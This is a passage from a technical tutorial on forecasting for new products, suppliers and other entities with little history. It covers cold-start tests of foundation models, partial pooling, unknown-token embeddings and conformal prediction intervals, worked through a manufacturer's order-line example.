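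The data must include each part's actual launch. A part whose records begin in the first month of the data set was probably already in use, so that month shouldn't be treated as its launch. Some parts will also be withdrawn before month 12. If they count towards only the early points on the curve, the error may seem to fall just because parts that are hard to forecast have dropped out. Each comparison should therefore use the same parts throughout.

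For a series without season or trend, simple arithmetic gives the expected shape of the curve. In the earlier lateness example, the overall mean misses a new supplier's lines by 5 days, and each supplier's lines vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 3. The average of the supplier's own first *n* lines misses the next one by

√(3² + 3²/*n*)

which is 4.24 days after one line, 3.35 after four and 3.12 after twelve. Most of the improvement comes from the first few records, and no amount of history reduces the error below 3 days. A seasonal series may improve again once its history covers a full year.

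A forecast made 12 months after launch has more history to draw on than one made at launch, and it may also be easier because the part is established. To separate these effects, the manufacturer runs a second version of the test on parts that have been in use for over a year. It forecasts the same three months for each part, supplying only the latest 0, 1, 4 or 12 months of history. This shows how much of the improvement is due to history, though the error to plan for still comes from the launch version.

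Michael and colleagues ran a test of the second kind, but on the two new data sets they never gave a model fewer than about a hundred past values. More history usually reduced the error, up to a point. When Chronos-2 forecast the Polish grid a day ahead, its error fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of history to 4.4% with 624. On the Romanian traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% with 180 seconds of history to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460.

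The error measure must also work for a new product. Many forecasting studies divide the error by the typical change in the product's own history, which doesn't exist at launch. A common alternative is the symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. It runs from 0 to 2 (some authors multiply by 100), and forecasting either double or half the actual value gives 0.67. But when actual sales are zero, any positive forecast scores 2, whether it was for one unit or a thousand. For slow-moving parts, dividing the sum of the absolute errors by total actual use is safer.

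### Simple forecasts to beat

A launch forecast needs to be compared with something a planner could produce in a spreadsheet, such as the average of the part's category, the most similar existing part, or the average of last year's launches, aligned by months since launch instead of by date.

Suppose the manufacturer uses 10, 30 and 50 units of a new part in its first three months, because production of the machine that contains it is building up. The simple forecasts might look like this:

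| Forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category average | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Most similar part | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Last year's launches | 20 | 40 | 45 | 8.3 |

Only the forecast based on last year's launches includes the slow start, because the other two come from established parts. The ranking would change if the new part were a revision that replaced an old part number overnight. If actual use were then 58, 62 and 60 units, the forecast from the most similar part would miss by 1.3 units on average, the category average by 20 and last year's launches by 25. The manufacturer should score revisions and new designs separately, and a complicated model is worth having only if it beats the best simple forecast for each.

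### Solar plants with simulated histories

Forecasters can use physics to simulate a history for some entities that lack one. In *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026) forecast the daily output of new solar installations. They used 440 sites: 300 around Sydney, 100 in the United Kingdom, 30 in the United States and 10 in Alice Springs. For each site, they hid the real output and generated an artificial past from the site's description and local weather records.

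Their generator, OPAQUE, calculates how much sunlight reaches the tilted panels each hour, reduces the output as the panels heat up, and subtracts losses from dirt, wiring and ageing. They also tried PVGIS, a solar database run by the European Commission. They then used these artificial histories to forecast with five foundation models, two methods that repeat past values, and Prophet, a classical method that fits trend, seasons and weather effects.

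There were three tests. In the cold-start test, each model had only the artificial history and forecast a whole year at once. In the second, it forecast 15 days at a time, and real measurements were added to its history after each step. In the third, it also forecast 15 days at a time, but its own forecasts were added instead of measurements. The table gives the mean absolute error with OPAQUE histories, in kilowatt-hours a day per kilowatt of capacity.

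| Forecaster | Uses weather | Artificial history only | Measurements added | Own forecasts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Yes | 1.006 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 1.016 | 0.514 | 1.025 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 1.019 | 0.537 | 0.985 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 1.056 | 0.599 | 1.063 |
| Moirai 2.0 | No | 1.297 | 1.109 | 1.318 |
| TiRex | No | 1.356 | 1.061 | 1.598 |
| Repeat last season | No | 1.606 | 1.629 | 1.615 |

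In the first condition, each model had a full artificial history but no measurements, which Longarini and colleagues describe as having no context. The four methods that use weather fall within about 0.05 of one another, though Longarini and colleagues report this spread for all the models. They also report that errors roughly double compared with the second condition, which is true of only some models. Without measurements, the errors of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 were about twice as high, while Moirai's was only 17% higher.

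The models also forecast a year ahead in one condition and only 15 days ahead in the other. The third condition helps separate the effect of shorter steps from that of the measurements, because it uses 15-day steps without any measurements. The models that use weather had about the same errors there as in the cold-start test, so shorter steps alone did not help them. The improvement came from the measurements, probably because they reflect how a particular installation departs from its specification, for example because a tree shades it. The averages cover a year in which the measured history grew from nothing to almost twelve months, so we cannot tell from them how many days of measurements were enough.

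The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, the simulator's own output. Longarini and colleagues checked both simulators against real output in the test year and reported the errors for each group of sites. Weighted by the number of sites, the mean absolute error was about 0.89 for OPAQUE and 0.77 for PVGIS, compared with 1.006 for the best forecaster using OPAQUE histories and 0.907 using PVGIS histories. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same days, but OPAQUE also had a lower percentage error than Prophet and Chronos-2 in all four groups. On the first day, an operator would apparently have done better to use the simulator's output directly than to feed it to a forecasting model.

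The choice of simulator also mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing OPAQUE with PVGIS reduced the cold-start errors of the weather-using methods by about 0.1, twice the spread among those methods. All these results are optimistic because the models and simulators received the actual weather for the days they were predicting. No physical law predicts demand for the manufacturer's brackets, so the manufacturer would have to build an artificial history from similar parts, which is likely to be less accurate.

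### Forecasting from a description

RAID, a system developed by Arunkumar and colleagues, finds products similar to a new one by their written descriptions. A multilingual language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the system picks the 20 products whose lists are closest to the new product's. It rescales their sales histories to a common mean and spread and averages them, which gives the pattern of sales over time but not their level. A separate small network estimates the mean and spread of the new product's sales from its description. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, adds the variation that the average lacks.

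In tests on five data sets, the error fell sharply as the number of similar products used rose from 1 to 10, stayed level up to 50 and rose beyond 100. This is a reason for planners to average several similar products instead of relying on the nearest one.

The main test covered nine data sets, including Amazon product sales, Walmart and Ecuadorian supermarket sales, Russian and Brazilian online shops, and visits to Spanish Wikipedia pages. On test products with no history, RAID ranked first by sMAPE on six data sets, and its average rank among eleven methods was 1.3. LightGBM, using only fixed attributes, came second at 2.2. Moirai averaged 5.9, TimesFM 7.6, Chronos 7.8 and the overall mean 10.7. When products had their full history, LightGBM came first at 2.1, TimesFM and Chronos each averaged 3.8, and RAID averaged 3.9.

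With only nine data sets, two average ranks had to differ by at least 5.03 for the difference to be statistically significant. RAID ranked significantly better than TimesFM and Chronos, which cannot use descriptions. Its lead over LightGBM, a much simpler method that uses attributes (an approach covered in the next section), was only 0.9, too small to show that RAID is better.

That comparison also used some history. The foundation models need at least one input value, so Arunkumar and colleagues gave them the series' mean over the training period. If this was the test product's own mean, as the description suggests, the foundation models received the scale of a supposedly new product and still did worse. When the input was all zeros, their sMAPE rose to its maximum of 2.

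Even the winning forecasts were poor by ordinary standards. RAID's sMAPE ranged from 0.65 on two of the Amazon sets to 1.35 on the Wikipedia set. A forecast that is always double the actual value scores about 0.65, and one that is always five times too high scores about 1.35. RAID's error was lower without history than with it on four of the nine sets. Either the two tests covered different products or RAID makes poor use of history, so the tables can't show how much history improves a forecast.

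Arunkumar and colleagues asked eight language models to predict weekly sales of 20 Amazon electronics products from their titles and descriptions. GPT-4o's predictions were 119 times actual sales, and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were 173 times. When the prompt for Gemini also included the average sales of five similar products, its median prediction was 0.46 times the actual figure. This was roughly the right level, but the forecast was flat and missed the changes from week to week. The samples were small and newer models have since replaced these two, so the ratios may not apply to current ones. Including sales of similar products is still sensible, because a product description rarely contains any information about sales volume.

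### Forecasting a whole life cycle

Product sales also decline eventually, and a manufacturer deciding how much capacity to build needs to know when sales will peak and how high. In *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a launch into phases. Before launch, forecasters have only the product's description and the histories of similar products. Soon after launch, they have a few noisy observations, and later the product's own history is long enough for ordinary forecasting methods.

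Their model covers the first two phases. It combines attributes such as category, price tier and brand with the life cycles of related products, and adds the new product's own sales as they arrive, without retraining. Like RAID, it uses a diffusion model in the machine-learning sense. Marketing researchers use the same term for older formulas, such as the Bass model of 1969, which describes how a product spreads as some people adopt it independently and others imitate them. The Bass model restricts every life cycle to one family of curves. Methods that copy past products are more flexible but still tend to repeat shapes that have occurred before.

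The new model produces many complete possible futures instead of a separate forecast for each month. Suppose demand has a 10% chance of exceeding the manufacturer's capacity in each of the next 12 months. If the months rise and fall together perfectly, the chance of at least one shortage during the year is still 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%. Monthly forecasts alone can't distinguish these cases, but the manufacturer could estimate the chance from the share of simulated futures that contain a shortage.

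Zhou and colleagues tested the model on the life cycles of Intel processors and on the adoption of open language models on online platforms, where a few releases attract most of the attention. They report better point and probability forecasts on both than Bass-type models, Bayesian updating methods and other machine-learning forecasters produced. Processors are unusually well suited to learning from related products because they have detailed specifications and regular successors. A manufacturer trying the method on its own parts should score pre-launch forecasts separately, because a model that improves quickly after launch can have a good average over all phases even if its pre-launch forecasts are poor.

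### A known series with an unfamiliar input

A forecaster can also fail on a product with years of history if someone sets an input outside its past range. An order-line model can fail in a similar way on the bracket supplier's first four-tonne casting. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tests six foundation models on this problem with a benchmark of 88,476 series. Every model received the full history of the series and the future values of the input, such as a planned price or drug dose.

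The benchmark defines four scenarios by comparing the planned input with the same series' past:

- In-distribution: the planned values lie within the past range, such as a discount that the shop has offered before.
- Out-of-support: a number leaves its past range, such as a 40% discount on a product that has never had one above 20%.
- Policy-switch: one kind of action replaces or joins another, such as a buy-one-get-one offer after ordinary discounts.
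- Policy-onset: an action begins where there was none before, such as a product's first discount.

The series come from four sources. A simulator of tumour growth provides 12,548, and German river gauges provide 38,992, with the flow upstream as the input. Another 7,936 are blood-pressure records of intensive-care patients who were on ventilators or receiving drugs that raise blood pressure. The remaining 29,000 combine real patient data with simulated treatments and outcomes.

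Pan and colleagues compared each model's error in a new scenario with its in-distribution error on the same source. The error in the new scenario was higher in 52 of 54 comparisons. The exceptions were TimesFM and Moirai in the policy-switch scenario with simulated treatments, where the error hardly changed. The table shows how many times higher the error was, from the least to the most affected model.

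| Source | Out-of-support | Policy-switch | Policy-onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator | 1.2–1.3 | 2.0–3.9 | 24–57 |
| River gauges, moderate change | 1.8–2.1 | – | – |
| River gauges, extreme change | 5.1–7.1 | – | – |
| Blood pressure | – | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Simulated treatments | – | 1.0–1.1 | 1.7–2.3 |

The figure of 24 to 57 is far above the rest, and part of it may come from how the benchmark measures error. The benchmark divides the forecast error by √(s² + 0.01), where s is the typical step between consecutive values in the series' past. If a forecast misses by 2 units, it scores about 4 when past steps were 0.5 and about 18 when they were 0.05. An untreated tumour probably changes more smoothly than one under treatment, so the score for starting treatment would be higher even if the forecast were no worse. Unlike the policy-switch series, the policy-onset series also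 have no in-distribution counterpart with the same kind of history.

The river figures have another explanation besides novelty. A change counts as extreme when the upstream flow goes beyond its past range by at least the full width of that range, as in a flood, and floods are hard to forecast even for a model that has had examples of them. The chemistry study in the previous section accounted for this kind of difficulty by comparing its model with one that had examples of the missing reaction. Pan and colleagues suggest supplying series in which the new treatment occurred, but leave that for later work. They also ran the benchmark only once, without error bars, and did not check whether the models' pretraining data included related data. Still, the direction of the result is consistent across very different sources.

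The benchmark scores the direction of change separately, because a manager deciding on a price cut may care most about whether sales will rise. Suppose sales are 100 now and will be 104 next month. A forecast of 99 is off by 5 but wrongly predicts a fall, while a forecast of 115 is off by 11 but correctly predicts a rise. One score is the share of all steps where the predicted direction is correct, and another is the same share for only the steps where the action changes. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both.

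The size of the errors and the share of wrong directions did not always rise together. On the river data, Chronos-2's error rose fivefold under extreme changes, but its share of correct directions also rose, from 0.53 to 0.60. When treatment began in the tumour simulator, four of the six models predicted the right direction at fewer than 30% of the steps where treatment changed, which is much worse than guessing. They probably extended the tumour's past growth and gave too little weight to the planned treatment. Someone using those forecasts to choose a treatment would have concluded that the treatment made things worse.

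The manufacturer can run a small version of this test on its own records. It finds the months when a product's price first went outside its earlier range, or when the product was first discounted, and forecasts sales for those months using only data from before the change. It then compares the errors with those for months when the same products had familiar prices, and counts how often the forecast got the direction of the change in sales wrong.

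## Falling back on what similar entities have in common

If an entity holdout shows that a model predicts badly for new suppliers, the manufacturer still has to decide what the model should predict for them. Until a supplier has delivered something, the best evidence is what similar suppliers have done. A *fallback prediction* therefore ignores the supplier's identifier and uses its attributes or the average of a wider group. As deliveries arrive, the supplier's own record should gradually replace the fallback.

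### Graceful degradation as a test

Engineers use the term *graceful degradation* for a system that loses some performance when conditions worsen but doesn't collapse. The manufacturer can turn this into two conditions that its model either meets or fails:

1. On unseen entities, the model's error is no higher than that of a model trained without the identifier.
2. The model's error on an entity falls as that entity's records accumulate.

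Testing the first condition requires a baseline. For suppliers, the manufacturer builds one by removing the supplier code and every field computed from a supplier's history, then training and tuning a second model on the same lines. The baseline keeps the part code, because a new supplier may well make a known part. In the entity-holdout example, model A's predictions for unseen parts were off by 6 days, while those of model B, which used only attributes, were off by 4.8, so model A fails the first condition by 1.2 days.

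A model that adds entity codes to its inputs can do worse than the baseline on new entities because it can use the codes to fit patterns it could have learned from the attributes. If most suppliers in one country deliver late, the model can learn that lateness separately for each supplier's code and give the country little weight. Its prediction for a new supplier from that country then leaves out most of the country's effect.

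Two equally good models will differ a little in any test, so the manufacturer should set a tolerance in advance, say 0.2 days. It calculates the difference between the two models' errors for each held-out supplier, then resamples whole suppliers to get an interval for that difference. The model passes if the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.1 days, but if it runs from −0.6 to 0.9, the test had too few suppliers to tell whether it passes.

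To test the second condition, the manufacturer gives the model the first 0, 1, 3 and then 10 lines of each held-out supplier, and each time measures the error from the eleventh line onwards. Using model B for unseen entities and model A for all others automatically meets the first condition but may fail the second, because model A takes over after a single delivery and may give that delivery far too much weight.

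### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* avoids this abrupt switch by estimating each supplier's average as a compromise between its own orders and the average over suppliers. Suppose suppliers' average lateness varies around a group mean of 4 days with a standard deviation τ of 3 days, and each supplier's orders vary around its own average with a standard deviation σ of 5 days. (In the entity-holdout example these figures were 4 and 3, so a supplier's history was worth more there.) The estimate for a supplier with *n* orders is

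*w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × group mean

Both parts can be wrong. The average of *n* orders differs from the supplier's true average by chance, with variance σ²/*n*. The group mean differs from it because suppliers differ, with variance τ². The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

*w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²τ²

This is smallest when *w*σ²/*n* = (1 − *w*)τ², which gives

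*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

When a supplier has no orders, the weight on its own average is 0, so the prediction is the group mean, 4 days late. After three orders averaging 10 days late, the weight is 9 ÷ (9 + 25/3) = 0.52, and the prediction is 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 4, or about 7.1 days late.

The weight can also be written as *n* ÷ (*n* + σ²/τ²). Here σ²/τ² is 2.8, so the group mean counts the same as 2.8 orders. Insurers have long used this formula to set premiums for customers with short claims histories, and actuaries call the weight *credibility*. Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, trace the formula to Bühlmann's 1967 work.

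The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in days) in predicting a supplier's next order.

| Orders on file | Weight on own average | Partial pooling | Own average only | Group mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.83 | – | 5.83 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 5.62 | 7.07 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 5.42 | 5.77 | 5.83 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 5.19 | 5.24 | 5.83 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 5.08 | 5.08 | 5.83 |

For a new supplier the error is √(τ² + σ²) = √34, or about 5.83 days, compared with 5 days for a supplier whose true average is known, so a prediction interval for a new supplier should be about 17% wider. A model that predicts the group mean at first and then uses only the supplier's own average fails the second condition, because its error rises from 5.83 to 7.07 days after the first delivery.

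Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, treat the two simpler methods as extreme cases of the same model. If τ is zero, all suppliers are alike and the group mean gets all the weight. If τ is infinite, other suppliers provide no information and each supplier's own average gets all the weight, as in a regression that fits a separate, unrestricted coefficient for every code.

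The manufacturer has to estimate τ and σ from its records. Suppose that, among suppliers with ten orders each, the variance within suppliers is 25 and the variance of the suppliers' averages is 11.5. Chance alone would give the averages a variance of 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, so the remaining 9 is τ². Software for *mixed-effects models*, the statistical family that includes partial pooling, does this calculation for suppliers with unequal numbers of orders. The target encoder in scikit-learn also has an automatic setting that estimates from the data how far to pull each average towards the overall mean.

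The formula gives the smallest squared error of any such weighted average, even if suppliers' averages don't follow a bell curve. *Subject-specific Deep Neural Networks for Count Data with High-cardinality Categorical Features* (2023) similarly found in simulations that a wrong assumption about the shape of the group effects hardly changed its predictive accuracy. It matters much more whether a new supplier resembles the suppliers used to calculate the group mean.

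### Choosing a closer group

In the models described in *Prediction in Multilevel Models*, each group varies around a mean that depends on its own attributes, so the mean can differ between suppliers. Suppose half of the manufacturer's suppliers are domestic and average 2 days late, and the other half are overseas and average 6. This difference accounts for 4 of the 9 units of variance between suppliers, leaving 5 unexplained.

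The prediction for a new overseas supplier is now 6 days, and the typical error for new suppliers falls from 5.83 to √(5 + 25) = 5.48 days. The supplier's own orders also count for less, because the starting point is better. After three orders that average 10 days late, the weight on that average is 0.375 and the prediction is 7.5 days.

Groups can also be nested, such as part, part family and all parts. A draft handbook chapter, *Target Encoding*, describes pulling each group's average towards that of the next level up instead of straight towards the overall mean. Suppose all parts average 4 days late, and the estimate for castings, after pooling, is 8.5 days. The estimate for a new casting with no orders is then 8.5 days. For a casting with three orders that average 12 days late, and a weight of 0.4 on that average, the estimate is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 9.9 days. For the first part from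 a family that the manufacturer has never bought, it is 4 days.

Some new entities have known relatives. *TabMixNN* (Akdemir, 2025) presents neural-network software that can estimate a new individual's effect from related individuals, a method from animal and plant breeding. If a supplier runs 6 days later than the group mean of 4 days, and the manufacturer assumes a correlation of 0.5 between sister companies, a new sister company's estimated effect is 0.5 × 6 = 3 days. Its prediction is then 4 + 3 = 7 days. The correlation is the least reliable part of this estimate, because the manufacturer may have few pairs of sister companies to estimate it from.

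### Neural networks with group effects

*Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2026) uses a flexible neural network to predict the part of the outcome that all groups share from the attributes, then adds an effect for each group. The model assumes that these group effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. A new group has no records to shift its estimated effect from zero, so for a numerical outcome such as lateness, the best prediction is the shared part.

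If the outcome is "late" or "on time", the shared part still determines which is more likely, but it overstates the certainty. Suppose it gives a new supplier an 88% chance of being late (log-odds of 2), and supplier effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. A program that sets the new supplier's effect to zero would report 88%, but averaging over the effects the supplier might have gives about 78%.

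Slavutsky and colleagues tested the method on the 2012 PISA survey, an international assessment of school students, with schools as the groups. They compared it with the no-identifier baseline, a network without school effects. In all six countries, school effects greatly improved predictions for students at known schools. For new schools the improvement was modest, but the method did no worse than the baseline, so it met the first condition. The small gain may have come from better weights on the attributes, because the school effects absorbed differences that the attributes would otherwise have had to explain.

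The network also did well on new groups in a test with microscope images, where the groups were imaging sites. Networks that received the site as a one-hot code or an embedding were more accurate than the mixed-effects network on known sites, but their predicted probabilities were worse. On new sites, the mixed-effects network had both better accuracy and better probabilities. But when Slavutsky and colleagues simulated data with a linear relationship, an ordinary mixed-effects model did better than the network in about 70% of settings, mostly by small margins.

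How much known entities gain depends on how many records each one has. *Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) simulated 100,000 records divided among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 categories. Group effects had no significant advantage over the best alternative when there were few categories, but did better when there were many, though they took considerably more computing time. The manufacturer has about eight lines per part and 125 per supplier, so it would probably gain more from pooling parts than from pooling suppliers.

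Setting an unknown effect to zero works only if zero represents an average entity. Akdemir's software can enforce this by making the effects add up to zero during training. Ordinary embeddings have no such constraint. This may be partly why Csaky's brain-signal network did worse with zeros in place of people's embeddings than a network trained without embeddings.

### Training a vector for "unknown"

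A developer can also train an embedding for unknown codes. During training, the program replaces the supplier code on some lines with an *unknown token*. The model still has to predict those lines, so training adjusts the token's vector and teaches the rest of the network to rely on the attributes when the token appears. The program then gives any new supplier the same token.

In the earlier example with suppliers A, B and C, the network represented each supplier by a single number. Supplier D's number was untrained, so it shifted D's prediction randomly away from the overall mean of 5.33 days. If the program masks equal numbers of lines from A, B and C, training moves the token's number to about zero, which brings D's prediction to about 5.33 days.

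The developer has to choose which lines to mask. Taboola's *Preparing for the Unexpected* describes a system for recommending web content in which replacing all rare codes worked badly. That choice is easy to make because the model can't learn much about rare codes anyway, but the rare items differed from the rest, perhaps because they had done badly and the system had therefore recommended them less. A token trained on them learned what unsuccessful items have in common, whereas a new item may turn out to be popular.

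Taboola's engineers changed the procedure so that, in each pass through the data, the model first trains on the real codes and then trains again on a random set of examples whose codes are replaced with the unknown token. The same examples can therefore train both the token and the real codes. Only rare codes stay masked throughout, because the model might otherwise fit chance patterns in their few examples. The new procedure reduced the mean squared error by 15% compared with masking random examples once before training. The engineers measured this error with the unknown token in every evaluation example, and most of those examples presumably concerned known items. The 15% is therefore an improvement for existing items with their codes hidden, and the gain for new items could be different.

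The share of lines to mask depends on the amount of data. *TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Tubi that replaces each title's code with the unknown token 0.1% of the time. The data contain about 800 million watches, so a full pass would mask about 800,000 of them. At the same rate, the manufacturer would mask only 50 of its 50,000 lines, too few to train a vector well. Masking 5% would raise that to 2,500 lines.

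Padayachy and colleagues held out the 11 smallest regions in French motor insurance data as a test and relabelled the next six smallest as "unseen" in training. On the held-out regions, their measure of error for claim counts was 21.09 for a model that predicts the same claim rate for everyone and 20.28 for their basic network. Giving the network access to similar policies and their claims reduced the error only to 20.26. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without the region column, so we can't tell whether the "unseen" label worked better than deleting that column.

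The insurance data also show that masking small groups is sometimes sensible. In the study's regional figures, the held-out regions had 6.8 claims per 100 policy-years, which is closer to the rate in the six small, relabelled regions (7.2) than in the five large ones (7.5). However, Padayachy and colleagues also chose the test regions for their small size, so the similarity may not extend to a region that an insurer is entering for the first time.

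### Ten fallbacks compared in recommenders

*Improving Out-of-Vocabulary Handling in Recommendation Systems* (Shiao, Ju and colleagues, 2024) broadly compares vectors for unseen codes, or "out-of-vocabulary" values. It splits the data by date so that 20% of users and items appear only after training. Each figure in the table is the AUROC for new users, averaged over the nine combinations of three models that use attributes and three public data sets (H&M purchases, LastFM listening and Yelp reviews).

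| Vector given to a new user | Uses attributes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of several trained vectors, selected by attributes | Yes | 0.792 |
| One trained vector, selected by attributes | Yes | 0.782 |
| Output of a small network that reads the attributes | Yes | 0.778 |
| Average of all known users' vectors | No | 0.767 |
| One of a set of trained vectors, selected at random | No | 0.765 |
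| Zeros | No | 0.760 |
| One of a set of untrained random vectors | No | 0.749 |
| Output of a network that reads the attributes and a scrambled user code | Yes | 0.741 |
| Average of the most similar known users' vectors | Yes | 0.737 |
| Output of a network that reads only a scrambled user code | No | 0.724 |

The best method builds a new user's vector from the answers to a fixed set of random yes-or-no questions about the user's attributes. Each question has a trained vector, and the user's vector is the average of those for the questions answered "yes". Similar users have mostly the same answers, so they get similar vectors. To train the question vectors, Shiao and colleagues copied known users, hid some of the copies' attributes, and treated the copies as new. They kept the known users' vectors fixed at this stage, so predictions for known users didn't change.

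This method beat random selection among trained vectors, a common industry practice, by 3.74% on average. But zeros, which need no training, also beat random selection in six of the nine combinations and tied in one. The ranking varied a lot between data sets, and using attributes didn't guarantee a good result, since copying from the most similar known users came second to last. The comparison didn't include a model trained without user codes, and zeros can't substitute for one because the rest of the model was still trained with codes.

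### Identifiers built from content

Some newer recommenders avoid the problem by replacing arbitrary codes with *semantic IDs*, which describe an item's content. A program groups items by their text, images or video into broad clusters and then finer ones, and the ID lists an item's clusters in that order. For the manufacturer, a part's ID might be "casting, steel, over a tonne". *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used such IDs as inputs to ranking models, with better results for new items.

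*Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes a version that gives every level its own embedding, so the model would have one for "casting", one for "casting, steel" and one for the full ID. A new part uses the embeddings of the levels it shares with known parts, which creates a chain of fallbacks inside the network. By contrast, new codes that all start from the average embedding are identical at first, as *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out.

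The measured gains are small or mixed. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (2025) reports a 0.15% improvement across all ads in Meta's advertising system, but this figure doesn't show how much new ads gained. Salle and colleagues found no improvement in preliminary tests at Tubi, where the catalogue is smaller and changes slowly.

A chain also needs a default for when every level is new. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) studied recommenders that produce an item's ID one piece at a time. They never recommended a new item if any piece of its ID was missing from the training data. When all the pieces were familiar, success depended on how much of the sequence, starting from the broadest piece, had appeared in training. An order-line model with separate embeddings for each level can still use any levels that appeared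 in its training data.

### When the fallback misleads

A fallback based on established suppliers can be wrong for new ones. Suppose new suppliers average 7 days late in their first year, because they are still learning the manufacturer's drawings and paperwork, while established suppliers average 4. A prediction of 4 days is then 3 days too low on average, and the typical error for a new supplier rises from 5.83 to √(34 + 9) = 6.56 days. Partial pooling corrects this only gradually, leaving a bias of about 1.4 days after three orders and 0.7 after ten.

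Masking lines at random has the same weakness. Salle and colleagues also mask the row of the screen (the "carousel") in which a title appeared, and they explain that the model learns roughly the average over known rows for the masked code. A supplier token trained in this way represents the average of known suppliers, which large suppliers dominate, as they do the overall mean in target encoding. Choosing a supplier at random first, and then one of its lines, removes this bias, but the token still describes established suppliers.

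The manufacturer's records do contain evidence about new suppliers, because every established supplier was once new. The manufacturer can calculate the group mean from each supplier's first few orders, or mask only those lines when it trains the unknown token. Sixty of the 400 suppliers have only one line, so taking up to three from each gives at most 1,080 lines. As in the launch test for forecasters, the manufacturer should leave out suppliers that were delivering before the data began.

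The sample should include both suppliers that the manufacturer kept and those it later dropped. Using only suppliers with one order would make the prediction too pessimistic, because some of them got no further orders after the first went badly. Using only suppliers that the manufacturer kept would bias the prediction the other way.

A correct group mean can still predict poorly when the group contains two very different kinds of supplier. If half of new suppliers deliver on time and the other half deliver 8 days late, predicting the average of 4 days late gives the smallest squared error but is off by 4 days for every supplier. An attribute that separates the two kinds, such as whether the supplier keeps stock, would improve predictions more than a better way of averaging.

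## Prediction intervals that hold for a new entity

A buyer with a fallback prediction of 4 days late also needs a *prediction interval* to decide how much spare stock to hold. This is a range, such as 6 days early to 14 days late, that should contain the true outcome in a stated share of cases, often 95%. *Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside their intervals. It can match the stated share for known suppliers but be much lower for new ones.

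### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other computer scientists developed in the late 1990s, builds intervals from a model's past misses. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The manufacturer divides its order lines at random into a training part and a calibration part, and fits the model on the training part.
2. It predicts the lateness of each calibration line and records the size of the miss in days.
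3. It sorts the misses. For a 95% interval with 99 calibration lines, it picks the 95th smallest.
4. The interval for a new line is the prediction plus or minus that miss.

If the new line comes from the same source as the calibration lines, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 misses, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration miss is at least 95%. In general, the method gives each of *n* calibration misses a weight of 1/(*n* + 1) and places the remaining weight of 1/(*n* + 1) at infinity, because the new miss might be larger than all the others.

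The model's errors need not follow a bell curve, and the model need not be accurate, since a bad model only makes the interval wider. But the 100 lines must be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. A line from a new supplier breaks this condition if the other 99 come from suppliers in the training data.

### Why known suppliers give too narrow an interval

Dividing the lines at random is a row split, so most calibration lines come from suppliers whose averages the model learned in training. The model's errors are larger for a new supplier.

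Suppose all errors are normal, each supplier's orders vary around its own average with a standard deviation σ of 5 days, and the model has estimated every known supplier's average exactly. Calibration on known suppliers gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 × 5, or ±9.8 days. For a new supplier, the model predicts the group mean, so the prediction error has a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the suppliers' averages.

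| τ, in days | Standard deviation of the error for a new supplier | Coverage of ±9.8 days | Interval needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 91% | ±11.4 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 83% | ±13.9 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 62% | ±21.9 |

More calibration lines from known suppliers would only make the estimate of 9.8 more precise. Overall coverage wouldn't reveal the problem either. If new suppliers account for 0.12% of lines, 62% coverage on those lines lowers the total only from 95% to 94.96%.

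In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured this effect on simulated turbofan engines. Their models predicted how many more cycles an engine would run before failure, and every test engine was new. When they calibrated split conformal prediction on whole engines kept out of training, its 95% intervals covered 96% of outcomes. When they drew the calibration rows at random, so that the same engines supplied both training and calibration rows, coverage fell to 90%. In the worst-covered band of remaining life, it fell from 90% to 78%.

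The intervals from random rows were also about a quarter narrower, so they looked better unless someone checked them on new engines. Three other conformal methods lost 1 to 5 percentage points of coverage in the same comparison.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Keeping whole suppliers out of training removes most of the problem, but lines from one supplier still resemble one another, and a supplier with 900 lines would dominate the calibration. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve this with *hierarchical conformal prediction*, or HCP. For the manufacturer it works as follows:

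1. Divide the suppliers, instead of the lines, into a training set and a calibration set of *K* suppliers.
2. Fit the model on the training suppliers and calculate its miss on every line from the calibration suppliers.
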